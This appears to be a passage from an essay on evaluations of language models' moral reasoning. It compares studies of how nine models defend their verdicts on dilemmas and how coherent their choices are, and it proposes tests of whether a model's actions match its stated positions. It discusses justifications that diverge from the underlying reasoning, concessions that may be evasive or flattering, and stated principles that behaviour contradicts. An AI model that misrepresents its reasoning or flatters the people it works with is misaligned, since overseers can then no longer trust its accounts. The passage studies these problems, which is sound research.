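Henselmans and colleagues tested the same nine models as Libert and colleagues, on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. On a scale where 0.5 means a defence partly meets the criteria, the models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89. Their answers were almost always relevant. About 18% of defences failed on at least one criterion, usually because they gave insufficient grounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 produced two-thirds of these failures.

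Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is wrong for these dilemmas. They reason that a model that only copied the surface of moral arguments should fail when someone challenges the individual steps. The models didn't fail, which is evidence against crude copying. But models have also read a great deal of writing in which people defend their arguments, so a model could answer every question well and still have reached its verdict for some other reason.

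Each model used a different pattern of argument in its reasoning than in its justification on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much of the reasoning concerned consequences. Some of these differences may be labelling errors, because only one model classified the arguments. The researchers also had only the companies' summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning, and they couldn't examine GPT-5.4's at all because OpenAI encrypts it.

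Claude's defences failed 55% of the time, mostly because it qualified its original claim under questioning. Claude graded these defences itself, but they failed at about the same rate when GPT-5.4 graded them. Across all models, weak defences contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright only about 2% of the time.

Claude may not have done anything wrong. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse to report but, when asked about hospitals that punish people for reporting, says its advice might not hold there. Judges would probably lower its score, because its grounds no longer support the advice as first stated. But if the objection is good, Habermas would want the assistant to respond this way. Henselmans and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that a concession is a failure only when a justification addresses nobody in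 particular. When someone is there to accept or reject the justification, they say, a concession can be a step towards agreement.

They nevertheless interpret what they observed as evasion, but their evidence doesn't settle whether it was. They searched for concessions such as "you're right", but 97% of the defences contained none, and the scoring criteria don't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasion. GPT-5.4, which failed only 1% of the time, may be the best at arguing or just the least willing to concede. Because the test can't distinguish these explanations, its ranking of the models might be the reverse of one based on communicative action.

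### Arguing well and acting coherently

Since the two teams tested the same nine models, their results can be set side by side:

| Model | Defences that failed | Coherence of choices (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.61 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.67 |
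| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4 was the best at defending its verdicts but made the least coherent choices, while Claude was the worst at defending its verdicts and the third most coherent. The rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.46, though with only nine models this could easily be chance. The results don't suggest that a model that argues well will also act coherently.

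The disagreement can't be due to the models, but it might be due to the cases or the scoring. Henselmans and colleagues used written dilemmas and scored arguments, while Libert and colleagues used simulated jobs and scored choices. Llama's failures were also partly technical, because it often didn't mark off its final answer as instructed, and the judges then scored the wrong text.

### Someone who can say no

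None of these tests includes a second party with standing to object. The critical questions come from a model that has no stake in the answer, and the raters read about strangers. If the nurse were present, she could reject the assistant's reasons, and it would have to find better ones or withdraw its advice. Henselmans and colleagues mention a less demanding alternative, in which a model anticipates the objections of the people it affects. Habermas wanted an actual discussion, because those people may raise objections that nobody else would think of.

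Henselmans and colleagues call for tests in which a system has a role and the people affected by its decisions take part, so that a justified concession counts in its favour and a flattering one counts against it. The nurse's approval isn't enough to tell these concessions apart, since she might be pleased to win with a bad argument. A test could have the nurse raise an objection in some runs and the colleague who made the error raise the same objection in others. If the assistant accepts it from only one of them, it is probably responding to the person rather than to the objection.

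The tests also stop too early, ending after the last critical question without checking whether losing the argument changes what the model does. Libert and colleagues come closest to checking this, because they add information that settles a dilemma and test whether the model chooses accordingly. But some of that information is an authority's permission or prohibition, which a model can follow without weighing any reasons. An experimenter could use an argument instead. In the data task, the customer could explain why a direct answer would be misleading, and the experimenter could then check what the model tells the next customer who asks.

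None of the tests compared what a model says with what it does in the same case. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, yet only two of the 69 papers they surveyed used interactive scenarios. A tester could ask a model whether an agent at a chemical plant should wait for legal review, question it until it had settled on a position, and then put it in charge of the plant in a separate run. The order should vary, because a model that acts first may defend whatever it did. If the model's actions contradicted its stated position, the tester could show it the record and ask it to explain. People also act against their principles, but someone who accepts a norm can usually admit breaking it without inventing a new norm to fit what they did.
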